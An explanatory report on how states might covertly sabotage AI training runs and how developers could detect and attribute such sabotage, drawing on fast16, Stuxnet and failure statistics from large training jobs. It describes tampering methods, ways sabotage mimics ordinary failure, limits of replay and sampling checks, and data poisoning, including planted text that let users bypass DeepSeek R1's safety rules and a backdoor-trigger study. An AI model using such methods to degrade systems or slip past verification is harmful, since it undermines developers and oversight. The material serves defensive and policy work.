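# Detecting and attributing covert violations of pledges not to sabotage AI projects

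## What would a pledge not to sabotage AI projects forbid, and what must be shown to prove a breach?

A no-sabotage pledge is a public promise by a state not to sabotage other states' AI projects. One state can make it alone, or two can make it to each other. Sabotage means deliberate action that damages, degrades or delays a project. A covert violation is a breach that the responsible state hides or denies. Such a breach is hard to prove because AI projects also fail for ordinary reasons. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an act and which government, if any, was behind it.

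Suppose a company is seven weeks into training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of what AI can do. The model's errors on test questions have fallen every week, but now they stop falling. The engineers go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved some days earlier, and rerun the training from there. The errors stop falling at roughly the same level.

The company has four explanations to consider. The stall may be an accident, such as a software bug, a bad batch of data or failing chips. An insider, someone with legitimate access to the project, may have tampered with it over a grievance or for someone else's money. A proxy, such as a hacking group that a foreign government helps or tolerates, may have broken in. Or a rival state's own intelligence service may have sabotaged the project. An insider may also be paid by a foreign service, so identifying who tampered with the project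 may not end the inquiry.

### What a training run needs

A training run is the long computation, on thousands of chips, that produces an AI model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Software feeds in a batch of data, measures the error in the model's predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The run therefore needs code, data, chips, power and staff, and an attacker can get at any of them. A small mistake in the code can slow the learning without stopping the run. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model is worse or behaves as the attacker wishes. The chips work in parallel and constantly exchange results, so wrong numbers from one can reach the others. Sometimes a chip computes a wrong result without raising an error message, a fault engineers call silent data corruption.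 A power cut is noticeable because it halts the run, and the company loses whatever the chips have computed since the last checkpoint. Staff write the code, choose the data, hold the passwords and decide whether to investigate a stall.

All of these things also go wrong without sabotage. The base rate of a given kind of failure is how often it happens when nobody is attacking, and without some idea of that rate, the company cannot tell whether its stall is unusual.

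### Where the line would fall

Espionage takes a project's secrets but leaves the project running, as when someone copies a model's weights, while sabotage harms the project, as when someone alters or deletes them. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. A hacker who can read the weights may be close to being able to change them, and an intruder caught before doing any damage could have come for either purpose. A pledge that forbids only damage would not cover that intruder.

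The word "delay" would also give the drafters trouble. American export controls on advanced chips aim to limit the capabilities of Chinese AI models (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). If any deliberate delay counted as sabotage, these controls would put the United States in breach as soon as it made the pledge. A usable pledge would have to forbid only interference with a project's own code, data, equipment, power or people. It would also have to cover proxies, because a promise that "the state will not sabotage" could still allow sabotage by a criminal group that the state declines to arrest.

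On one reading of international law, a pledge not to sabotage AI projects would forbid some acts that the law may now allow. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to develop AI. They think data poisoning is unlikely to violate the United Nations Charter's ban on force. It would violate the customary rule against intervention only if it coerced another state over matters which that state is entitled to decide for itself. Corrupting data to dictate China's choices might meet that test, but a carefully limited operation might not.

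Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, just as they find none against espionage, though they say they are not recommending such operations. Their reasoning would apply equally to a Chinese operation against an American laboratory. It is also uncertain, because they concede that there is very little state practice from which to judge what counts as coercion by cyber means. Still, if they are roughly right, a good deal of covert sabotage is lawful today, and a pledge would be the first clear prohibition of it.

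### Why a state might do it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states have strong reasons to sabotage one another's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

Their argument concerns superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state close to building it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may acquire weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. They argue that the rivals will disable the project before either outcome occurs, because both threaten the rivals' survival.

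Hendrycks and his co-authors also think that rivals can sabotage an AI project fairly easily. Burying a data centre to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long and would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. A state that races for a monopoly on advanced AI must therefore expect others to wreck its project before it finishes. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hold that the AI superpowers are already in this condition and that it needs no treaty, only a shared recognition of the facts.

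*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder of ways a state could disrupt a rival's AI project. The state first uses espionage to identify targets, then turns to covert sabotage. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, while hackers subtly degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If covert methods are too limiting, the state may escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, then to physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. The paper considers physical attacks probably unnecessary.

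Part of the reason is that covert methods work well against AI training runs. Training is non-deterministic, so the same code and data need not give exactly the same model twice, and the results are hard to predict even when the software has no bugs. Sabotage can therefore look like an ordinary failure. Some attacks also leave few signs of intrusion and so, in the paper's words, bring "minimal diplomatic fallout". For the same reasons, a company whose run has stalled may struggle to tell whether it was sabotaged.

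Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. But a victim who cannot tell an attack from a bug may miss a real attack or suspect one that never happened. Elsewhere in the paper, when discussing AI-assisted attacks on power grids and water systems, they warn that difficult attribution tempts attackers and raises the risk of escalation between great powers.

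The paper proposes several ways to make the standoff more stable. States could build data centres far from cities, agree to leave ordinary consumer AI services alone, and share off-switches. They could also accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a site and report only whether it complies. According to the paper, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand these measures. A no-sabotage pledge would give up that leverage. Other writers dispute whether such a standoff would be stable at all. The paper's account of what states will do is a forecast based on their incentives, and the precedent it relies on comes from uranium enrichment.

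### Where governments stood in December 2026

India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, but as of December 2026 no government was publicly known to have made a similar pledge about AI projects. Such a pledge is most likely to come out of the talks between the United States and China. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

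Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced commitments to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported both from a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same two points from the Chinese side. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters they agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions sabotage of AI projects.

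Outsiders' advice also says little about sabotage of AI projects. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice on models that help with cyberattacks, help people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or fail in ways that could wreck critical infrastructure. They advise against aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom they quote, hoped for more, including red lines around "AI-enabled cyber operations" and model theft. Those red lines come closer to a pledge against sabotage, but one around attacks made with AI would not necessarily protect AI projects from attack, and stealing a model is espionage rather than sabotage.

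MacCarthy and Schonander do point to a form that a pledge might take. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, each affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither made his commitment conditional on the other's, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Two parallel statements against sabotage would be easy to write but harder to rely on than the nuclear ones, because a government has its own reasons to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, whereas refraining from sabotage mainly benefits its rival.

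The incident channel is the part of this diplomacy that a victim of sabotage might use, but Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using it and what the notices would contain. In remarks reported by EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent says each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A government that suspects sabotage behind a stalled training run would need to ask whether the other side caused it, and the published descriptions do not provide for that question, let alone for an honest answer.

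### What the victim would have to show

Some attacks on data centres are clearly deliberate, and the attacker is usually obvious. Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Iranian drones hitting Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones knocking out three data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres.

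To prove a covert breach, the victim must show that harm occurred, that someone caused it deliberately, and that a particular government was responsible.

Harm can be hard to establish when the alleged sabotage led to a mediocre model rather than visible damage, such as a burnt-out electrical transformer. Nobody knows how good the model would otherwise have been, so the company can compare it only with a forecast. The model may have fallen short because its design had reached its limit.

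To show that someone acted deliberately, the company has to rule out innocent causes or find traces of tampering, such as a code change that no authorised person made. On most readings, sabotage also requires intent to do harm, so a spy whose faulty software accidentally crashes a server has harmed the run but not sabotaged it.

Attributing sabotage to a government means tracing it from a computer or user account to a person, from the person to an organisation, and from the organisation to the government. Any of these steps can fail. For example, an engineer may confess to planting a fault but not know who was paying them.

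The uncertainties in these findings compound. Suppose the victim is 90 per cent sure that harm occurred, 80 per cent sure that any such harm was deliberate, and 70 per cent sure that, if it was deliberate, a certain government was behind it. The probability that this government broke its pledge is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. The figures are invented, but a victim can be fairly confident of each finding and still be only about 50 per cent sure that the government broke its pledge.

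However, the evidence may not arrive in that order. If analysts find malicious software in the training system and recognise it as the tool of a particular foreign intelligence service, they have evidence about both intent and responsibility. The discovery may also prompt engineers to look for damage they had missed.

### Three ways to be wrong

In a false alarm, the victim mistakes an accident for an attack and accuses, or retaliates against, a government that did nothing. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Xiao adds that this ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis. Xiao is writing about AI systems in general,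 but the warning applies well to a failed training run.

A detection is missed when the company mistakes an attack for an accident or doesn't notice it. The company may then spend months redesigning a model that wasn't faulty, or dismiss a competent engineer, while the saboteur keeps their access and can attack again.

Misidentification means recognising an attack but blaming the wrong party. This can happen even when a contest appears to have only two sides, because under MAIM any rival that feels threatened has a motive for sabotage, so the most obvious suspect may not be guilty. A saboteur can also plant evidence that implicates someone else, which is called a false flag.

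A company can miss fewer cases of sabotage by treating more failures as suspicious, but if most failures are innocent, this will produce more false alarms. Better technical diagnosis reduces both errors but does much less to prevent misidentification, because tracing people, money and orders across borders usually takes intelligence that no AI company has.

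## What do known cases of covert technical sabotage show about detection?

The closest known precedent for sabotaging a training run is fast16, malware that corrupted simulations of nuclear explosions. Like a training run, such a simulation is an expensive computation whose correct result nobody knows beforehand. Engineers who get a disappointing result can blame the design, the software or the computer, and have little reason to suspect sabotage.

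### How fast16 falsified a calculation

Fast16's developers compiled its main parts in the summer of 2005. According to *Fast16* (2026), an analysis by the American security firm Symantec, the malware attacked LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that simulate car crashes, explosions and materials under stress. It altered the programs' instructions as the computer read them from disk. The changes took effect only when the user was modelling high explosives and the simulated material had passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and only the shock of an implosion bomb compresses it past 30. Anyone who tested an infected computer by simulating a car crash would have got the right answer.

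In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a uranium core until it can sustain a chain reaction, and engineers run simulations to see whether a design squeezes hard enough. Fast16 lowered the figures for the pressure inside the core. In one version that Symantec describes, the reduction grew in a straight line as the simulated density rose, from nothing at 30 g/cm³ to 99 per cent at 60. For a density ρ between those values, the malware therefore multiplied the true figure by

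1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30.

At a density of 31 this takes off about 3 per cent, and at 33 about 10 per cent.

David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear weapons programmes, estimated that engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual in a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent. His estimate appears in the journalist Kim Zetter's article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, published in Zetter Zero Day. On the formula above, the error stays within that range up to a density of about 31.5, so fast16 would have been hardest to detect in simulations that only just passed the trigger.

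A reduction that small could still make a sound design look like a failure. The engineers might have added explosives or reworked their equations, and the next simulation would have disappointed them too. Albright thinks this would have wasted time and lowered morale, but doubts that any of the false results affected real hardware.

Symantec is less sure how the results looked to the engineers. In its own test, the tampered program showed more compression than a correct one would, which might make a weak design look good. Because fast16 changed single values but not related ones, an expert might have noticed the inconsistency.

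Fast16's victims may have noticed its effects. The malware had separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw anomalies and went back to the older release, and that the saboteurs, who must have had continuing intelligence about them, then attacked that release too. If so, the engineers detected the harm but wrongly blamed the newer release.

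Fast16 copied itself across the local network, so repeating the calculation on a second computer there would have given the same wrong answer. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis of the malware, a check on a separate system would have foiled the operation. If the company in the earlier example used the same cluster and software for its rerun, the repeated stall makes a passing glitch unlikely but does not rule out sabotage.

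### How fast16 came to light

The first public trace of fast16 appeared in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, Territorial Dispute, helped the agency's hackers recognise other groups' malware on computers they had broken into. The Intercept (2018) reported that, for most groups, the tool looked for only two to five telltale signs. The tool's list of file names included fast16, with the unusual advice "Nothing to see here – carry on".

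The leak contained the name but not the malware. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through many antivirus programs. Zetter dates the upload to October 2017, while *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a report by the Chinese security firm Antiy, puts it in 2016. The file lay unnoticed until 2019, when Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the American security firm SentinelOne found it. Guerrero-Saade was looking for early malware built around Lua, not for sabotage. Lua is a scripting language that several advanced hacking groups had favoured.

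Guerrero-Saade and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, then needed until April 2026, and the help of AI tools, to publish an account of what the software did. Even then, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk could tell that fast16 falsified high-precision calculations, but not which ones. They identified three programs it might have targeted, which were a Chinese package for designing buildings, a Portuguese one for modelling water, and LS-DYNA. In Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), published within days, an independent researcher worked through the falsifying routine step by step and still could not identify the physical process. The routine contained the numbers 19, 48 and 60, in units the researcher could not determine, and the researcher guessed that it made some material look stronger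 than it was. The 19 is probably the density of uranium, and 48 and 60 appear among the densities that Symantec later worked out from the code.

Symantec consulted Albright's institute and supplied the missing explanation of the physics in an analysis that The Hacker News (2026) covered in May, almost 21 years after the developers compiled the malware. Investigators had needed a stolen list, an anonymous upload and advice from nuclear specialists. As far as anyone knows, no victim's complaint contributed.

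### Who was attacked, and by whom

Researchers have established what fast16 does and identified two of the programs it targets. Anyone with the file and the right software can check these findings, but researchers have to infer who wrote fast16 and who its victim was.

Albright's case for Iran as the target rests on the date, the access that the saboteurs needed and the focus on uranium. Academic publications also show that Iranian researchers used both programs in those years. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found many later Iranian studies that probably breach the ban on modelling nuclear explosives in Iran's 2015 agreement with world powers. Those studies came long after fast16, so they show a lasting interest in such modelling but are weak evidence of whose computers the malware infected. Albright cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

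A 2007 US intelligence assessment complicates the case because it concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before fast16 was compiled. Israeli and German intelligence believed that the work resumed in 2005. Albright also thinks it resumed, but on a much smaller scale and only through computer simulation. If he is right, the simulations were almost the only part of the programme left to sabotage.

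The first evidence that the United States or an ally wrote fast16 is the NSA's list, in which the agency told its hackers to carry on when they came across the malware. Its sophistication suggests that a state built it, and its purpose would fit the American and Israeli campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. But the NSA could have known about fast16 without having built it. SentinelOne does not name a government, and none has admitted responsibility.

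Zetter points out that fast16 and the Stuxnet worm were contemporaries. Fast16 was compiled in 2005, and Stuxnet's developers registered internet domains for the worm in November 2005 and tested it early in 2006. SentinelOne presented fast16 as at least five years older because it counted to Stuxnet's exposure in 2010. The two may have belonged to one campaign, which would strengthen the case that fast16 was American or Israeli, but only if Iran was fast16's target.

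Antiy also rejects the five-year gap, but it mainly objects to the disclosure. It praises SentinelOne's technical work and treats American authorship as fact, but calls the publication psychological warfare. SentinelOne published in April 2026, when negotiations in the Middle East were close to collapse and a renewed war against Iran was possible. Antiy argues that SentinelOne chose that moment to intimidate Iran with a display of American power. Its evidence of motive is circumstantial: the timing, SentinelOne's government contracts and its executives' links to official bodies. Antiy also has its own quarrel with SentinelOne, because a SentinelOne researcher had publicly attacked Antiy's terminology for American hacking.

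An early diagnosis of sabotage can be far off. Working from three programs that SentinelOne had identified as possible targets, Antiy described a weapon that could lead engineers to build unsafe bridges and dams. Symantec's analysis the following month found a much narrower purpose.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, by raising the pressure inside them and disrupting their speed. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the failing machines looked healthy. Fast16 could have the opposite effect, making a working design look faulty.

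According to Zetter's Zero Day, the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, and a Dutch agent installed it in the autumn of 2007. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted its role. The developers wanted Stuxnet to cause small amounts of damage over a long period so that engineers could not pinpoint the problem. When a centrifuge breaks while its instruments show nothing wrong, the failure looks like a manufacturing defect.

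Stuxnet ran undetected for about three years. A later version then spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash. Those crashes, rather than the broken centrifuges, led VirusBlokAda, a security firm in Belarus, to detect it in June 2010. Fast16's developers had taken more care to avoid this kind of discovery. Their malware spread only within the local network and did not install itself on computers that had any of 18 security products, which may help explain why it stayed hidden so much longer.

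Even the harm from Stuxnet is hard to see in Iran's overall production figures. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) points out that Iran's total production of enriched uranium rose during the attack. Production might have risen faster without Stuxnet, but Iran would have needed a reliable forecast of its own progress to show that. The company with the stalled training run would likewise need a reliable forecast to show that sabotage had slowed it.

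### North Korea's failed missiles

Outsiders have no malware to examine from North Korea's missile programme, so they must judge from the failures alone whether sabotage caused them. North Korea launched its intermediate-range Musudan missile eight times in 2016, and only one flight succeeded. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in March 2017 that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the programme. Many launches had failed since then, but the experts they consulted disagreed about whether the attacks were responsible.

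The missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis, one of the sceptics, pointed out in *Foreign Policy* in April 2017 that most North Korean launches in those years had succeeded. The failures came mainly from new designs, which often fail in any country.

Much of the dispute depends on how often a new missile of this kind fails without interference. If it fails half the time, seven or more failures in eight launches would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. If it fails three-quarters of the time, the figure is about 37 per cent. Both failure rates are invented, and nobody outside North Korea could supply the real one. The calculation also assumes that launches fail independently. A single uncorrected engine flaw could ruin one launch after another, which would make a run of failures even less surprising.

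Later events did not settle the matter. In 2017 North Korea turned to missiles with a different engine, and that July it successfully tested an intercontinental one. This fits Lewis's explanation, but it also fits sabotage that worked only on the older design. Even the Pentagon may not know the answer, because an attacker who tampers with an unreliable missile cannot easily tell which failures would have happened anyway.

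### Why sabotage looks like ordinary failure

Rovner and colleagues define sabotage as the weaponisation of friction to degrade a system from within. By friction they mean the ordinary sources of inefficiency in any organisation, such as technical trouble and disputes at work. Organisations usually cope with these, and the saboteur tries to make them worse. On this account, sabotage resembles incompetence because it works by adding to problems the victim already has. Iran's weapons designers had struggled with design faults and gaps in their scientific knowledge before 2003, and Albright thinks these difficulties probably lasted into fast16's time. A few more failed simulations would not have seemed strange to them.

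Rovner and colleagues also distinguish clandestine operations, which the victim doesn't notice, from covert ones, which the victim may notice but cannot attribute to anyone. Saboteurs have to break in clandestinely, but unlike spies, they then cause an effect the victim can see. A laboratory whose training run stalls at least knows that something is wrong, even though it might never notice that someone had copied its model's weights.

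A sabotage operation large enough to matter strategically runs a high risk of discovery, so a saboteur who needs to stay hidden is unlikely to change much. Rovner and colleagues conclude that sabotage works best in support of other measures, such as sanctions or diplomacy. This limit may matter less in a close technological race, where a state might gain a good deal from delaying its rival by a few months.

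Suspicion of sabotage can itself slow a project. Victims who know that something is wrong but not why may impose burdensome security measures and accuse one another. The harm can continue even after the victim finds the malware. According to Zetter, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment after Stuxnet was exposed and suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong.

Victims also exaggerate sabotage or see it where there is none. During the American War of Independence, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval shipyards, mistakenly believing that the American leadership fully backed the plan. Rovner and colleagues recount that British officers were convinced they faced a much larger and better-directed gang. After a train derailment killed 151 people in India in 2016, the railway minister alluded to sabotage and the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed by Pakistan.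 Forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track, and investigators filed no charges. An official responsible for poor maintenance has an interest in blaming a foreign enemy, and so does the manager of a failed AI project.

### The cases that nobody has found

The public knows about fast16 and Stuxnet only because their concealment eventually failed. When sabotage stays hidden, the victim's records show only a disappointing project. Stuxnet stayed hidden for three years and fast16 for two decades, but these periods are poor guides to how long sabotage usually stays hidden because they leave out operations that are still secret.

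The known cases also overrepresent malware, which leaves copies that researchers can study years later. An insider who quietly approves a faulty part leaves no such copies. Fast16 surfaced because of a leak from the NSA, and agencies that have had no such leak may have similar tools that remain undiscovered. Some victims keep their discoveries secret. Rovner and colleagues suggest that a government may do so to rebuild its defences without alerting the saboteur, or to avoid public pressure to respond.

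The list of suspected cases, by contrast, probably includes some accidents, and the Musudan's failures may be among them. Neither list gives a usable estimate of how often states sabotage one another's projects, so a company investigating a stalled training run can't infer from the small number of confirmed cases that sabotage is rare.

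## How would a developer tell a sabotaged training run or dataset from an ordinary failure?

Engineers know far more about how often training runs fail on their own than about how often anybody sabotages them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training one of its large models, gives the best-known count. The run used about 16,000 chips and stopped 466 times in 54 days; 419 of those stops were unexpected, or roughly one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

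Failures are still routine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total, assuming the usual eight chips to a server. The paper lists the cause of only 7 of the 678 interruptions as unknown. It puts the rate on 100,000 chips at one failure every 18 minutes. That is a much larger increase than the number of chips alone would explain, so a rate measured on one cluster is a poor guide to the rate on another.

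*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system at the Chinese company behind TikTok. In three months, the system identified 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one, such as jobs that hung. People also cause many failures. *L4* (2025), an analysis of 428 failed training jobs, ranks hardware as the most common cause, followed by users' mistakes in code or settings.

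Counting failures is a weak test for sabotage. A run that stops nine times a day stops about 63 times a week, and if the stops are independent, chance will often move that figure by eight either way. Three extra stops a week caused by sabotage would not stand out. The developer has to look at individual failures, and some kinds of failure are much easier to notice than others.

### Crashes, spikes and shortfalls

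Crashes are easy to notice, and engineers can usually find where they began. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. Finding the reason takes longer, and a company with thousands of idle chips may not wait for it. ByteDance's policy is to remove suspect machines quickly rather than work out exactly what went wrong. Across 19 of its largest jobs, removing machines resolved about a third of the failures, and trying again resolved another 23 per cent. This keeps the run going, but if a saboteur caused a fault only once, the engineers would probably dismiss it as a passing glitch.

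A spike is a sudden jump in the loss, the measure of error that falls as a model learns. ByteDance's system treats a fivefold jump as a sign of a fault. Spikes have many innocent causes, including bad data, bugs and silent data corruption, but they also expose some crude tampering. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from covert modification, notes that adding random noise to a model's weights makes the loss rise sharply. The rise stands out against the values developers logged with earlier checkpoints.

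The hardest failure to notice is a training run that finishes without errors but produces a model slightly worse than forecast. With no error to trace, developers have no particular point in the run to investigate. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks that lower a model's general performance relatively easy to detect, because tests of its abilities will reveal the decline. That is convincing for a model that has become worse since it was last tested, but a new model has no earlier results, so the company can compare it only with the forecast.

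### Forecast, change log and restart

The forecast usually comes from smaller runs. Developers train a series of small models, plot the final loss against the amount of computation, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. Suppose the curve has the form

L = k × C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation and k is a constant. The exponent is only an illustration. On this curve, a final loss just 1 per cent above the forecast is what the company would have expected from a run with 18 per cent less computation. A saboteur could thus waste nearly a fifth of the project's computing, and the company would need a forecast accurate to within 1 per cent to see it.

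If the stalled run's result is within the forecast's usual error, the company has no good evidence of harm. Even a result well outside that range may be due to the design. The forecast can also hide sabotage. If the small models it is based on learned from the same poisoned data as the large one, they will have performed worse too, making the forecast too pessimistic, and the large run may match it exactly.

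Next the engineers check the change log for anything that changed shortly before the trouble began. They'll nearly always find something. In the same three months, ByteDance's staff stopped jobs 9,582 times to adjust code or data, and one job on 1,000 chips started 28 times in ten days. Engineers often can't tell the type of cause from the symptom either. Among ByteDance's larger jobs in one month, 41 illegal memory accesses came from engineers' code and 21 from the hardware or system software.

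Undoing recent changes is a quick way to test them, and it resolved about 9 per cent of the failures in ByteDance's 19 large jobs. If the problem persists after engineers undo the logged changes, those changes are probably not to blame. But the log may be incomplete, and an insider with enough access may be able to edit it. ByteDance said an intern had interfered with training in 2024. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can rewrite. They would also like developers to record the weights, settings and data batches at every training step, but concede that this would probably need an impractical amount of storage.

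Restarting from a checkpoint shows whether the trouble was temporary. If the run then goes well, the most likely explanation is a brief hardware or network fault. If it stalls again, as it did for the company in the earlier example, the engineers can go back to older and older checkpoints to find when the problem began, and then reread that part of the log. A restart doesn't remove bad data, because the run will read the same batches again.

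### Repeating the same steps

Engineers learn much more from repeating a run if they can compare the repeat with the original number by number, but they normally can't do this for a whole run. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) explain why in *SciCheck*, a method for verifying that someone trained a model as they say they did. Training starts from random weights, so two honest runs of the same procedure end in different but equally valid models. Even if both runs start from the same weights, chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Over a short stretch, however, runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same batches in the same order should agree except for rounding.

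Engineers can remove the rounding differences as well if they give up some optimisations. Salpekar and colleagues did this to find chips that miscalculate. They had each server repeat the same training steps and save a checkpoint, and treated any server whose checkpoint differed from the others as suspect.

Some faults appear only when many machines work together. ByteDance's engineers look for these by rerunning a reduced version of the job on groups of machines, then regrouping the machines and running it again. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, each group consists of four neighbours, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second round, each group takes every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. The engineers would suspect machine 13 because it is the only one in both failing groups.

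If the repeats disagree, particular machines are at fault, whether through accident or sabotage. If the repeats match bit for bit and the stall remains, random hardware faults are very unlikely, but the cause could still be malicious code on every machine, as with fast16. Such code may also stay inactive during tests. For example, ByteDance's quickest check runs a single training step of a reference model on a fixed input, so it would miss software that interferes only with long runs.

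If a training run stalls, the company should repeat the steps on machines that a different team controls, using software that team has built from the source code. An intruder would have to alter both systems in the same way to make their results agree. If the second system starts from the same checkpoint, code and data but gets a different result, something is wrong with the hardware or the built software on one side. Engineers can then swap components one at a time until the difference disappears. If the second system stalls too, the cause is probably something both systems share, such as the source code, the data or the model's design.

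This independence makes the comparison somewhat less precise. Different chips and differently built software round differently, so the results won't match exactly and the company must decide how large a gap to accept. Nguyen and colleagues set their limit by repeating stretches of an honest run and measuring how far the results drift apart. Tampering that moves the weights by less than this limit would go undetected by this comparison.

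Repeating an entire frontier run would cost about as much as the run itself, so the company would check only a sample. If an attacker has altered a share s of the stretches in a run, and the company repeats k stretches chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one altered stretch is about

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If the attacker altered every stretch, repeating one is enough. If the attacker altered one stretch in a hundred, repeating ten gives a just under 10 per cent chance of including an altered one, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 300 repeats. The company must also keep its choice of stretches secret until it has locked the checkpoints, or the attacker can leave those stretches alone. Nguyen and colleagues draw the stretches only after the trainer has entered a fingerprint of the checkpoints in a tamper-evident record.

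Their method also includes a check that needs less computation, which compares statistics from each training step with those of an honest run. One statistic measures how consistent the adjustments to the weights are. If an attacker reverses the direction of a share s of these adjustments, the statistic is multiplied by (1 − 2s)². Reversing a quarter of them cuts it to a quarter of its normal value, which is easy to detect, but reversing 1 per cent leaves it at 96 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues tested the whole method on networks with at most 500,000 weights, millions of times smaller than the largest models, so the figures may not hold for a frontier run.

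### What a dataset's records can prove

If every repeat stalls in the same way, the data become a likely cause. Engineers compare hashes to find out whether a file has changed since the company approved it. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and altering even one letter changes it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends recording the hashes of training data, before training begins, in a log that can be added to but not edited, so that nobody can swap a file and quietly change its record to match.

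Banerjee and Aarne would add a signed history of where the data came from, including the address and download time of each web page and the name of the model that wrote any AI-generated text. Developers should also log every filter they apply. With such records, investigators can use a hash that no longer matches to identify which file changed and between which two checks, and the access records may show who could have changed it. Hashes are less useful for the model itself during training, because its weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

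A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the company collected. If an attacker has already put poisoned text on a public website, the company will download it, sign it and store it safely, and every later check will succeed. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this happened to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that its developers used for training, and users could then get round the model's safety rules.

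### How little poison it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training data, meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger was a certain phrase, and the intended behaviour was to produce gibberish.

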